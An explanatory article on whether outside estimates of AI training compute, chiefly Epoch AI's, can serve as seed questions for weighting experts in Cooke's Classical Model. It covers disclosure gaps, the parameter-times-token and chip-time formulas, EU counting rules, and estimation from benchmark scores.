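# Outside estimates of AI training compute as answers for testing experts

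## Seed questions and undisclosed training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step such as an addition or a multiplication. Researchers use training compute to compare the scale of models and extrapolate the growth of the field, and the European Union's AI Act includes a threshold based on it. Most of the leading developers do not publish the figure for their models, so the available numbers are mostly outside estimates. These come chiefly from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute whose staff work from published details, leaks, spending and test scores.

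People who run expert panels need to know how far to trust each expert, and one established way to find out is to ask the experts some questions with known answers. Training compute is an obvious subject for those questions when the panel is about AI. But an outside estimate of training compute is only loosely a known answer, and an analyst who treats it as exact may blame the expert for the estimator's error.

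### Expert elicitation and seed questions

Expert elicitation is a formal procedure for getting experts to state their beliefs about an uncertain quantity as probabilities. Governments and companies use it when they need a number but lack the data or models to calculate one. According to Colson and Cooke's *Expert Elicitation* (2018), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission first tried to standardize the practice in 1975 and found that its experts differed widely. To decide which experts to believe, Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed in 1988 that they be tested against data. The method that grew out of this proposal is called the Classical Model, and analysts have since applied it in volcanology, public health, investment banking and other fields.

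Experts in a Classical Model study answer two sets of questions. Target questions are the ones the study is meant to answer. Seed questions, which Colson and Cooke call calibration questions, have answers that the analyst already knows or will learn before the analysis ends. Experts normally give three values for each question. If an expert estimates the weight of a year's commercial fish catch at 10, 15 and 30 million pounds, the expert sees a 5% chance that the catch is below 10 million, even odds that it is above or below 15 million, and a 5% chance that it is above 30 million. The expert therefore sees a 90% chance that the catch is between 10 and 30 million pounds.

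With enough seed questions, the analyst can check such ranges. An expert whose probabilities are right should expect one answer in ten to fall outside the 90% range. Over ten questions, such an expert would have three or more misses about 7% of the time, four or more about 1%, and five or more about 0.2%. The calibration score is a similar probability, computed from where the answers fall relative to all three stated values. A very low score means that the expert's ranges are hard to reconcile with the facts. Since anyone can avoid misses by giving enormous ranges, the analyst also computes an information score, which rises as the ranges narrow, and multiplies the two. The product sets the expert's weight in the combined answer to the target questions, and an expert whose calibration score falls below a cutoff gets no weight. Calibration dominates the product because, within one study, information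 scores typically differ by a factor of about three, while calibration scores differ by several orders of magnitude.

The weighting can leave most experts with no influence on the result. Colson and Cooke's main example is a 2012 study of invasive species in the North American Great Lakes, in which nine experts answered 13 seed questions and 41 target questions. The seed questions asked for fish landings, days of sportfishing and similar totals for 2006, which US government agencies had not yet released. The experts' calibration scores ranged from 0.45 down to about one in a billion, and two of the nine received all the weight. An equal-weight average of the nine scored 0.044, and the weighted combination scored 0.928. Both scores come from the same 13 questions that set the weights, which favors the weighted combination, but the spread among individuals is still striking because all nine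 were established specialists.

The Great Lakes panel was not unusual. In 33 studies from 2006 to March 2015, only 87 of 322 experts had a calibration score above 0.05, the conventional threshold for rejecting a statistical hypothesis. One common form of the weighting gave all the weight to a single expert in 15 of the 33 studies. Overall, Colson and Cooke report, performance-weighted combinations were more accurate and more informative than equal-weighted ones. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) summarizes critics' objections to the method. They point out that the calibration score is not a proper scoring rule, meaning one under which experts do best by stating what they really believe, and that the weights are sensitive to the choice of seed questions. Colson and Cooke reply to the first objection that the weighting becomes proper as the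 number of questions grows. The second is harder to answer, and it is especially serious when the answers to the seed questions are in doubt, because the method can reduce an expert's influence to zero based on ten or so of them.

*Elicitation in the classical model* (Quigley, Colson and colleagues, 2018) defines seed questions as items from the experts' own field whose true values the analyst knows, or will know, but the experts do not. Colson and Cooke add that a seed question must be precise enough that all the experts read it the same way, and that it should be closely related to the targets. It should not be an almanac question, such as the population of Venice, because specialists do no better on those than anyone else and their performance on them does not predict their performance in their field. They also note that reviewers who do not accept the seed questions as a fair indicator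 of ability on the targets will reject the weights too.

*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites the decision analyst Robert Clemen's suggestion that the Classical Method probably needs more than ten seed questions to work well. Most of the 33 studies had exactly ten. Each extra question takes up the experts' time, and good ones are hard to find.

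Training compute is an appealing subject for questions that test experts on an AI panel. Many of the panel's target questions concern events years away, so they can't provide an early check on the experts. Questions about compute can have answers now. The answers are numerical and span a huge range, and there are thousands of models to ask about. Compute is also closely related to some of the targets. As Costa notes in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), quantitative forecasts of AI often tie a dated milestone to a trend, and training compute is one of the usual trends. Epoch AI has extrapolated that about 30 notable models will have passed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. An expert judging that forecast would need a good sense of how much compute existing models took. Compute questions are less suitable for a panel on, say, the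 effect of AI on wages, where an expert could be excellent on the targets and have no sense of how much compute models take.

The analyst should know the answer to a seed question, and this condition is hard to meet for questions about training compute. In the Great Lakes study, a government agency published the totals. No agency publishes the training compute of AI models, and an analyst who wants an answer will usually take it from a database. The recorded value may differ from the compute actually used, which often only the developer knows.

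### What training compute measures

Training a language model sets its parameters, a very large set of adjustable numbers. The developer feeds the model text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts each next token, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make the right prediction more likely. Each token requires arithmetic involving the parameters, so the number of operations grows with the size of the model and the amount of text. Tokens are specific to language. Our World in Data's *Datapoints used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2025) counts images for vision models and timesteps for game-playing models, and warns against comparing data sizes across domains. Operations are a common unit for all these models.

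*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) distinguishes two stages in training a modern language model. Pretraining gives the model its ability to predict text, and reinforcement learning then teaches it to solve science problems, write code and behave as an assistant. Epoch AI's definition of training compute, which Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* reproduces, covers pretraining and the fine-tuning that follows. The final training run is the training that directly produced the released model, not the experiments the developer ran beforehand. Most published figures are meant to describe only that final run.

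Two counting conventions can change a compute estimate. Chips often perform a multiplication and an addition as one fused step, which Epoch AI counts as two FLOP to match how manufacturers state chip performance. Counting it as one would halve the total for the same run. Epoch AI also makes no adjustment for numerical precision, so an operation on 8-bit numbers counts the same as one on 32-bit numbers, though it is much less demanding. FLOP, a count of operations, is also easily confused with FLOP/s, a speed in operations per second. A machine that performed 10¹⁵ operations per second would need nearly 16,000 years to perform 5 × 10²⁶, which is why developers spread a run over many thousands of chips.

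That number is roughly the size of the largest known training run, which was for xAI's Grok 4, according to an undated summary by Epoch AI. The other figures below come from Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, from about mid-2025.

| Model | Developer | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.8 |
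| Grok-3 | xAI | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 22 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | about 5 × 10²⁶ | 24 |

Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP in training. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost about $490 million and used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. There may have been a larger training run since. The summary that lists Grok 4 as the largest run puts the largest AI data center at the equivalent of about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips, while Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated on November 5, puts it at 1.5 million. The dashboard does not list a largest training run.

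It does report that training compute for frontier language models has risen about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months and increasing some 10,000 times overall. A panelist who followed the field closely until a year ago and then stopped could therefore be wrong by a factor of five about the current frontier, even if everything they learned was correct.

### Who produces and reuses the estimates

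Epoch AI, founded in 2021, keeps the largest public database of this kind, with records on more than 3,700 models from the 1950s onward. It began as the dataset behind a single research report. Staff now run a weekly automated search for new models and add others by hand, aiming to include each major model within two weeks of its release. Epoch AI says the list is not exhaustive. Its core is a set of "notable" models, which are those that advanced the state of the art, were heavily cited or used, were historically important, or cost more than a million dollars to develop.

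When a developer has published a model's training compute, Epoch AI copies the figure. Otherwise its staff estimate the compute and record whether they based the estimate on a count of operations, the hardware and training time, the cost, or the model's scores on standard tests. They also grade their confidence in each record, from within a factor of about 3 to within a factor of about 30.

Other organizations reuse Epoch AI's figures. Our World in Data, a publisher of statistics, charts the database, which it retrieved on November 26, 2026. It separates models whose developers reported their compute from those whose compute Epoch AI estimated, and it puts the few records with no stated method in the estimated group. Epoch AI says that the Stanford AI Index, a yearly statistical survey of the field, and the UK government cite its research. Because Our World in Data takes its numbers from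 Epoch AI, a matching number on its site does not independently confirm an Epoch AI estimate.

Separate estimates are scattered among research firms and individuals who publish their reasoning online. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that leaked data analyzed by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, suggest OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. Epoch AI's GPT-4 figure is also based on hardware and duration, so the two may not be independent. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, by Forecasting AI Futures, quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who speculated from Anthropic's overall supply of chips that its Claude Mythos model took around 10²⁷ FLOP, twice the figure for Grok 4. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov revised some guesses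 about Anthropic's models after the company said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year had used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP. These estimates can provide a second opinion on a record, but they don't amount to a set of answers that an analyst could draw ten or twenty seed questions from.

### How much developers disclose

The need for outside estimates has grown as companies have disclosed less. The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a yearly assessment by academic researchers of how much AI companies reveal about their main models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies an average score of about 41 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Training compute was among the topics on which the companies were most opaque, along with training data and the models' use and impact after release. The average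 fell partly because the researchers rewrote the scoring criteria and added companies between the two editions. Changes at individual companies are easier to interpret. In 2024, when the researchers asked companies for formal transparency reports, several disclosed for the first time how many FLOP they had used to train their main models. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, reported 6 × 10²³ FLOP that year but gave no figure in 2025, although it still ranked among the three most transparent companies in the index.

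When a developer doesn't disclose a system's training compute, outsiders may still estimate it. Costa's audit of the evidence behind AI forecasts shows where they have succeeded. He collected 62 systems released up to August 12, 2026, and took their compute values mainly from Epoch AI and Our World in Data. All 35 open-weight systems, whose parameters anyone can download, had a value. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 had none, including every closed release from 2026 in the sample. Costa describes the 62 as an audit sample, not a census. He chose systems partly for the records he needed to relate compute to capability, which may have favored open models with a compute figure. That selection less easily explains the missing values for 2026, because it would have favored closed models with figures too.

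Epoch AI's mid-2025 list contains 33 models that Epoch believes took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Epoch gives no estimate for eight of them, including OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, beyond judging that they exceed the threshold. It cites a total that the developer reported directly for only one model, Inflection-2.

Undisclosed training compute makes it hard for a panel to find seed questions that both have reliable answers and resemble its target questions. The compute figures with the firmest basis mostly concern open-weight models, while the targets that AI panels care about tend to concern the most capable systems, which are mostly closed. Analysts are least likely to find any answer for the newest of these systems.

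Developers of open models do not always state their training compute. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) examined the documentation of 41 releases from 17 model families. Of these, 27 were open-weight, and the other 14 were more fully open, with training code and data also available. They applied 24 criteria from the Transparency Index, restricted to pretraining. Only two releases met the criterion on compute for final training. Some others gave a compute budget or a number of chip-hours, but without enough detail about the method or the training stage to qualify. Disclosure also did not reliably carry over from one version to the next. Across 24 comparisons of successive releases, there were six gains and ten losses on the compute criteria. For example, OLMo 3, which belongs to one of the more fully open families, lost the credit for final-training compute that OLMo 2 had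 earned.

Islam and Zaman's figure of 2 in 41 differs from Costa's 35 out of 35 partly because the samples differ, but mainly because Islam and Zaman asked whether the developer had documented its compute to a fixed standard, while Costa asked whether a value existed at all. The median release that Islam and Zaman examined met only 6 of their 24 documentation criteria. Training data size was one of the few things developers usually stated, with 37 of the 41 releases meeting that criterion. Anyone can count the parameters of an open-weight model. An outsider who has both numbers can work out the compute without the developer's help, and Epoch AI prefers this method to an estimate from hardware whenever it has enough information.

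## Calculating compute from model size, data and chips

Researchers usually calculate training compute in one of two ways. They multiply the size of the model by the amount of text it learned from, or they multiply the number of chips by their speed and running time. Either calculation is quick, but the inputs are hard to get because developers publish only some of them and outsiders have to guess the rest. Researchers also have to decide which parts of a model's development to count.

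### What counts as training

There was no standard way to measure training compute when Heim and Koessler wrote *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). The two most important sets of rules now are Epoch AI's, written for its database, and the European Commission's, written for companies that need to know whether their models cross the AI Act's compute thresholds.

Epoch AI counts a multiply-add as two FLOP whatever the number format. According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a page of the database's documentation, a model's total also includes the pretraining of any existing model that the developer built on. If a hospital fine-tunes one of Meta's Llama models on medical records, the new model's total includes Meta's pretraining. Epoch AI records fine-tuning compute in a separate column, which has entries for only 260 of 3,731 models. This column seems to show part of the total rather than an addition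 to it, because Epoch AI's *Records*, a companion page, defines the total as pretraining plus fine-tuning. The column for training time leaves out the time spent on the base model, so multiplying a fine-tuned model's recorded chips by its recorded hours gives too low a number for its total compute.

The European Commission (2025) published its rules in an annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. They are not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to its *General FAQ*. Like Epoch AI, the Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their number format. Unlike Epoch AI, it has two definitions of training compute, so one model can have two correct totals. For most general-purpose models, the term covers only the compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. To check whether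 a model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which the Act presumes a systemic risk, a developer must instead add up all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

The Commission lets developers use any method, provided they document their assumptions and the result is, in their best judgment, accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. For a reported total of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the true value should be between about 2.7 and 4.9 × 10²⁵. This tolerance applies to companies that can consult their own logs. Even Epoch AI's narrowest confidence label allows a much larger error.

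Both sets of rules exclude exploratory experiments, which can use substantial compute. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of the final training run (90% interval). They based this range, which also covers failed attempts, evaluation and fine-tuning, on evidence about three older language models (GPT-3, OPT-175B and BLOOM) and Meta's computing infrastructure. An expert who worked on a model and remembers the project's total compute could therefore give a figure two or three times the recorded value and be right about the project.

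Reinforcement learning after pretraining used to add very little compute. Heim and Koessler reported that fine-tuning usually took around 1% as much compute as pretraining and, apart from one small robotics model, at most about 14%. They recommended leaving it out. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research center, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) examined Tülu 405B, a model that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama. They calculated that one such step, training the model to prefer better answers, took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, five orders of magnitude less than the original training. But according to Epoch AI, this changed around September 2024. Most language models had until then received about 100 times as much pretraining as post-training, but developers found ways to use far more compute after pretraining, to produce what they call reasoning models. Transformer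 later reported that the two stages were beginning to use comparable amounts of compute. If the amounts become equal, an estimate that covers only pretraining will be half the total.

Reinforcement learning also makes compute harder to count, because the model generates much of its own training data. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to generate each move and about 10¹¹ FLOP to learn from it, so someone who counted only the learning would miss more than 99% of the compute. Erben and colleagues would include the self-play, and so would the Commission under its broader definition. A March 2026 copy of Epoch AI's files on DataHub, a site that hosts datasets, has a separate column for post-training compute.

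Rule-makers disagree more about synthetic data, which is text written by another AI model. Under the Commission's broader definition, developers must count the compute used to write it unless the data is publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Developers don't have to count the compute used to train the model that wrote the samples. Erben and colleagues recommend leaving out synthetic data that other developers could reuse. They compare it to text written by people and point out that an auditor could hardly tell which model had produced it. They acknowledge that a recital of the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. Epoch AI's file on frontier models has a separate column for the compute used for distillation (training a model on a stronger one's outputs) and synthetic data.

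Whether to count the compute used to generate training data can matter more than errors in the arithmetic. Suppose a model with 405 billion parameters generates a trillion tokens, and a developer trains a model with 8 billion parameters on them. By the formulas explained below, generating the tokens takes about 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP and training on them takes about 4.8 × 10²² FLOP. Counting the generation would multiply the small model's total by almost 18.

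A similar gap arises when developers combine existing models. Erben and colleagues consider a developer who combines ten models, each trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, into one. They recommend using the compute of the largest, which is 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission's guidelines say to include the compute behind all the combined weights, which would give 10²⁶ FLOP.

### Counting operations from parameters and tokens

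The simplest estimate for a language model comes from the arithmetic that each token requires. Most parameters are weights. In the forward pass, when the model predicts the next token, the chip multiplies each weight by an incoming number and adds the result to a running sum. Because this takes two operations per weight, the forward pass requires about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token.

During training, a backward pass follows, in which the software traces the error in the prediction back through the model. This takes two multiply-adds per parameter. One carries the error back to the previous layer, and the other determines how the parameter should change. The backward pass therefore takes 4 FLOP per parameter, twice as many as the forward pass, and the two together take 6. Erben and colleagues note that a frozen parameter, which the developer keeps fixed during training, takes only 4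 in total because the software skips the last step. For a model with N parameters that trains on D tokens, the training compute C is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

If the developer trains on the same data more than once, every pass counts toward D. In one of the Commission's worked examples, a model was trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion tokens. An estimator who counted the data only once would get an answer 164 times too small.

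Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a convenient example because it is a dense model, meaning that it uses all its parameters on every token. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta's paper on the model, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives the same figure for the training budget. The agreement suggests the inputs are right, but it isn't an independent measurement, since Meta may well have used the same formula.

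The formula leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares each token with the ones before it. Erben and colleagues included it in a more detailed calculation for Llama 3.1 405B and got 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 7% more. The published architecture explains the difference. The model has 126 layers and represents each token as 16,384 numbers, so attention adds roughly 2 × 126 × 16,384 FLOP to a token's forward pass for every token of context. This adds about 4% to the 2 FLOP per parameter for the 8,000-token passages that made up most of the training, and about two-thirds for the 131,000-token passages that made up about 5% of training, for a weighted average of about 7%. The simple formula would substantially underestimate the compute for a model trained mainly on very long documents.

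The formula can overestimate compute for very small models. Epoch AI's documentation includes a layer-by-layer calculation for the original transformer, which Google researchers introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* in 2017. It gives 3.1 × 10⁸ FLOP per token for the forward pass and about 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for the whole training run. The model has about 210 million parameters and trained on 7.5 billion tokens, so the simple formula gives 9.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, over a third more. Most of the excess comes from the tables that convert words into numbers. They contain about 62 million parameters, which the chip looks up instead of multiplying. In Llama 3.1 405B, the equivalent table is only about half a percent of the model.

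Many newer models use only some of their parameters on each token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and sends each token through just a few of them. The other experts do no work on that token, so N has to be the number of active parameters. The Chinese developer DeepSeek published the necessary details for DeepSeek-V2, which it released in 2024. The model has 236 billion parameters, of which 21 billion are active on each token, and it trained on 8.1 trillion tokens:

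6 × (21 × 10⁹) × (8.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Epoch AI uses the same value. An estimator who used all 236 billion parameters would get 1.1 × 10²⁵, which is 11 times too high and would wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold.

Estimators who use the same parameter and token counts will normally agree. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP for Qwen3-1.7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba with 1.7 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens. The Commission does not name the models in its examples, but one has the same size and token count and gives the same result. An error in either input causes a proportional error in the estimate, so a token count 10% too high makes the estimate 10% too high. For an open-weight model, estimators have to trust the developer only for the token count.

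### Multiplying chips by time and speed

When a developer keeps the token count or the model's size secret, an outsider may still know something about the hardware. The second formula is:

C = chips × time × peak FLOP/s × utilization

Peak FLOP/s is the maximum speed in the chip's specifications. Nvidia's A100, for example, can perform 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Heim and Koessler calculate that one A100 running at that speed for a week would perform 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. No large training run keeps its chips at full speed, because they spend some time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Utilization is the share of the peak that the run achieves. Epoch AI considers 30–50% typical for large runs, while Erben and colleagues give a range of 20–60% for language models.

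Epoch AI's worked example is ImageGPT, an image-generating model that OpenAI described in 2020. OpenAI's blog post stated that the largest version had trained for roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning the equivalent of 2,500 of Nvidia's V100 chips running for one day. It did not state the number format. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit numbers, since a major company was training the model in 2020, and this gives a peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s. It also assumed a utilization of 30%. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so:

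2,500 × 86,400 × (125 × 10¹²) × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

OpenAI supplied only one of the uncertain inputs, and Epoch AI had to assume the other two. The number format can matter more than the utilization, because it determines which peak speed applies. MedBERT, a model for medical records, trained for a week on one V100, but its developers did not report the number format or whether they used the chip's faster circuits. Epoch AI says these missing details could change the estimate by a factor of four.

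For GPT-4, the inputs come from the leak that SemiAnalysis analyzed, which put the run at about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. At the middle of that range and at full speed, the chips would have performed:

25,000 × 95 × 86,400 × (312 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Epoch AI's recorded value is 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 33% of that. Matching it requires a utilization of 35% if the run took 90 days, or 31% if it took 100. Both are plausible for a large run, but they don't confirm the record. A repost of the leak, Metaverse Imagen's *GPT-4 Tokens*, gives a utilization of 32–36% and a total of 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the leak may be the source of the recorded value as well as the inputs. OpenAI has not published figures that would settle this. A December 2025 analysis for Epoch AI, *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025), still used the same 90 to 100 days.

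The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* lists two other details from the leak, about 13 trillion training tokens and a training cost of about $63 million. The cost is about $1.10 per chip-hour, which suggests that someone multiplied a rental price by the same chip-hours, so it is probably not a separate check on the compute total. The token count is more useful. For 13 trillion tokens to require 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, GPT-4 would need about 270 billion active parameters. That is possible, because SemiAnalysis described the model as having more than a trillion parameters and using only some of them on each token. But the figures for tokens, chips and duration all come from the same leak, so if its source was wrong about the run, they could all be wrong.

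The inputs to these three estimates differ greatly in quality.

| Model | Input | Who supplied it | What an error would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion parameters | Meta, and anyone can count them | Very unlikely to be wrong |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 15.6 trillion tokens | Meta | 10% fewer tokens would mean 10% less compute |
| ImageGPT | 2,500 V100-days | OpenAI, as a rough figure | 2,000 would lower the total by a fifth |
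| ImageGPT | 125 trillion FLOP/s | Nvidia's specifications, if Epoch AI guessed the number format correctly | Another format could change the total several times over |
| ImageGPT | 30% utilization | Epoch AI's assumption | 50% would raise the total by two-thirds |
| GPT-4 | 25,000 A100s | Leak | 20,000 would lower the total by a fifth |
| GPT-4 | 90 to 100 days | Leak | Either end changes the total by about 5% |
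| GPT-4 | 312 trillion FLOP/s | Nvidia's specifications, assuming 16-bit numbers | Another format could change the total several times over |
| GPT-4 | About 33% utilization | Leak, or worked back from the total | 50% would raise the total by half |

Errors in several inputs multiply. If OpenAI had used 20% more chips than the leak indicates and achieved 20% higher utilization, total compute would be 44% higher than estimated. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, but nobody can count on that when most of the inputs came from one source.

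Executives are another source. For Grok-3, Epoch AI relied partly on statements by xAI and its chief executive, Elon Musk, about the hardware and training time. Sometimes the size of the cluster is unclear. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI used a range of 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips. An estimate for one model can also depend on the estimate for another. Inflection said it had trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP if Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4 is right. Epoch AI instead recorded 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the amount Inflection had reported for the previous version, because the newer model performed better and had probably taken at least as much compute.

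### When both methods are possible

Epoch AI prefers counting operations because hardware estimates usually require an assumption about utilization. Utilization is rarely reported. Of the 3,731 models in Epoch AI's records, 860 have an entry for the number of chips, but only 63 have one for model FLOP utilization, the measure Epoch AI prefers, and 25 have one for hardware FLOP utilization.

Model FLOP utilization counts only the operations that affect the final model, while hardware FLOP utilization counts every operation the chips performed. Developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and calculating them again later, which can add the equivalent of another forward pass and raise the total from 6 to 8 FLOP per parameter per token. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) cites a formula for training time that uses 8, from the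 developers of Nvidia's Megatron-LM software. An estimator who starts from all the operations the chips performed could therefore get an answer a third higher than 6 × N × D for the same run. The Commission tells developers that they need not count this recalculation.

Model FLOP utilization avoids the extra third, but it can make the hardware method circular. Developers calculate it from the number of tokens the chips process per second and the FLOP that each token requires. For the 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's first Llama model, *Efficient Parallelization Layouts* uses Meta's reported speed of 380 tokens per second on each A100 to calculate a utilization of 49%. Putting that 49% into the hardware formula returns the original operation count, so the hardware method provides a separate check only when the utilization comes from another source.

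Llama 2 70B allows such a check because Meta reported both the chip time, 1,720,320 A100-hours, and the training data, 2 trillion tokens. In its notes, Epoch AI assumes 40% utilization, which gives 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP by the hardware method. Counting operations gives 8.4 × 10²³, or 9% more. The two results would be equal at about 43% utilization. Epoch AI's record lists both methods and gives a total between the two results, 8.1 × 10²³. It also lists a utilization of 41.9%, but this is exactly what the total implies for that many chip-hours, so Epoch AI probably calculated it from the total, and it can't serve as further evidence.

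The two methods usually agree less closely than that. Erben and colleagues compared them on 23 models from Epoch AI's database whose developers had disclosed enough for both. The results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. Switching methods therefore typically changes the estimate by more than the 30% the Commission allows, even for unusually well-documented models. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers report both estimates and take their geometric mean, which would be within a factor of about 1.2 of each in the average case. They recommend the hardware method if regulators want only one, because it is simple, captures every kind of training and reveals less about a company's techniques. These advantages matter less to an outsider, who doesn't have the company's logs and has to guess the utilization.

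A bad guess about utilization can cause a large error. One of the Commission's unnamed examples is a language model with a billion parameters that took 370,000 hours on H100 chips. These details match Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. The Commission assumed 50% utilization and got 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. *ÜberWeb* lists Llama 3.2 1B at 5.4 × 10²² FLOP, based on a billion parameters and 9 trillion tokens. The first figure is 12 times the second, and utilization would have to be about 4% for them to agree. Small models may use large chips inefficiently. Meta also made this model by cutting down a larger one and training it partly on the outputs of others, so some of the chip time may have gone to work that the token count doesn't reflect. An expert asked how much compute went into Llama 3.2 1B could follow the Commission's method correctly and still miss an answer based on *ÜberWeb* by a factor of 12.

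## Inferring compute from benchmark scores and other outside signs

For many closed models, outsiders don't know the parameter and token counts, or the chips and time used for training. They can still see how well a model performs, what it costs to use and how fast it responds. Sometimes they also know roughly what the training cost or how many chips the developer has. Estimators have tried to infer training compute or model size from each of these signs.

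### Benchmark imputation

Models trained with more compute usually score higher on standard tests, so a score is some evidence of compute. To estimate compute from scores, Epoch AI first collects the scores of models with known compute on tests such as MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. For each test, it then fits a curve of score against the logarithm of compute.

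The curve is a sigmoid, an S shape that is flat at the bottom, where models are guessing, steep in the middle and flat again near the top score. A common form is:

S = L + (U − L) / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

Here S is the score, x is the base-10 logarithm of compute, L and U are the lowest and highest scores on the curve, m is its midpoint and k is its steepness. To estimate the compute of an unknown model, the estimator enters its score and solves for x:

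x = m + (1/k) × ln((S − L) / (U − S))

If the curve for a four-option test runs from 25% to 100%, with a midpoint at 10²⁵ FLOP and a steepness of 2, a score of 70% implies 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a score of 75% implies 1.4 times as much. Going from 90% to 95% multiplies the estimate by 2.4, so scores on a test that the best models have nearly mastered are a poor guide to their compute. Epoch AI found that scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, rise by about 12 percentage points with each tenfold increase in compute above 10²⁴ FLOP. At that rate, 3.6 extra points double the estimate, even though this is the steep part of the curve. Epoch AI takes the median of the estimates from different tests to limit the influence of any one unusual score.

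The choice of reference models also affects the result. Developers keep finding ways to get better scores from the same compute, so older models typically needed more compute to reach a given score. Including many of them would make the estimates for newer models too high. Epoch AI therefore fitted a curve to Meta's Llama 3 models alone and kept only reference models that scored at least as well for their compute as Llama 3 did. It expected the closed models it was estimating to be more efficient than Llama 3 too. The resulting estimates were 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

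### How well the method works on models with known compute

Epoch AI checked the method with a leave-one-out test. It removed a model with known compute from the reference set, refitted the curves and estimated the model's compute from its scores. In one version, it removed all three Llama 3 models at once.

| Held out | Known compute (FLOP) | Estimate from scores (FLOP) | Estimate ÷ known |
|---|---|---|---|
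| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 family: 8B | 7.2 × 10²³ | 3.5 × 10²³ | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 family: 70B | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.2 |
| Llama 3 family: 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 |

Across all the models tested, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. For comparison, counting operations and multiplying chips by time gave answers that differed by a factor of 1.4 on average in the study by Erben and colleagues. The largest error in the table is for DeepSeek-V2, which may have needed unusually little compute for its scores because it is a mixture-of-experts model.

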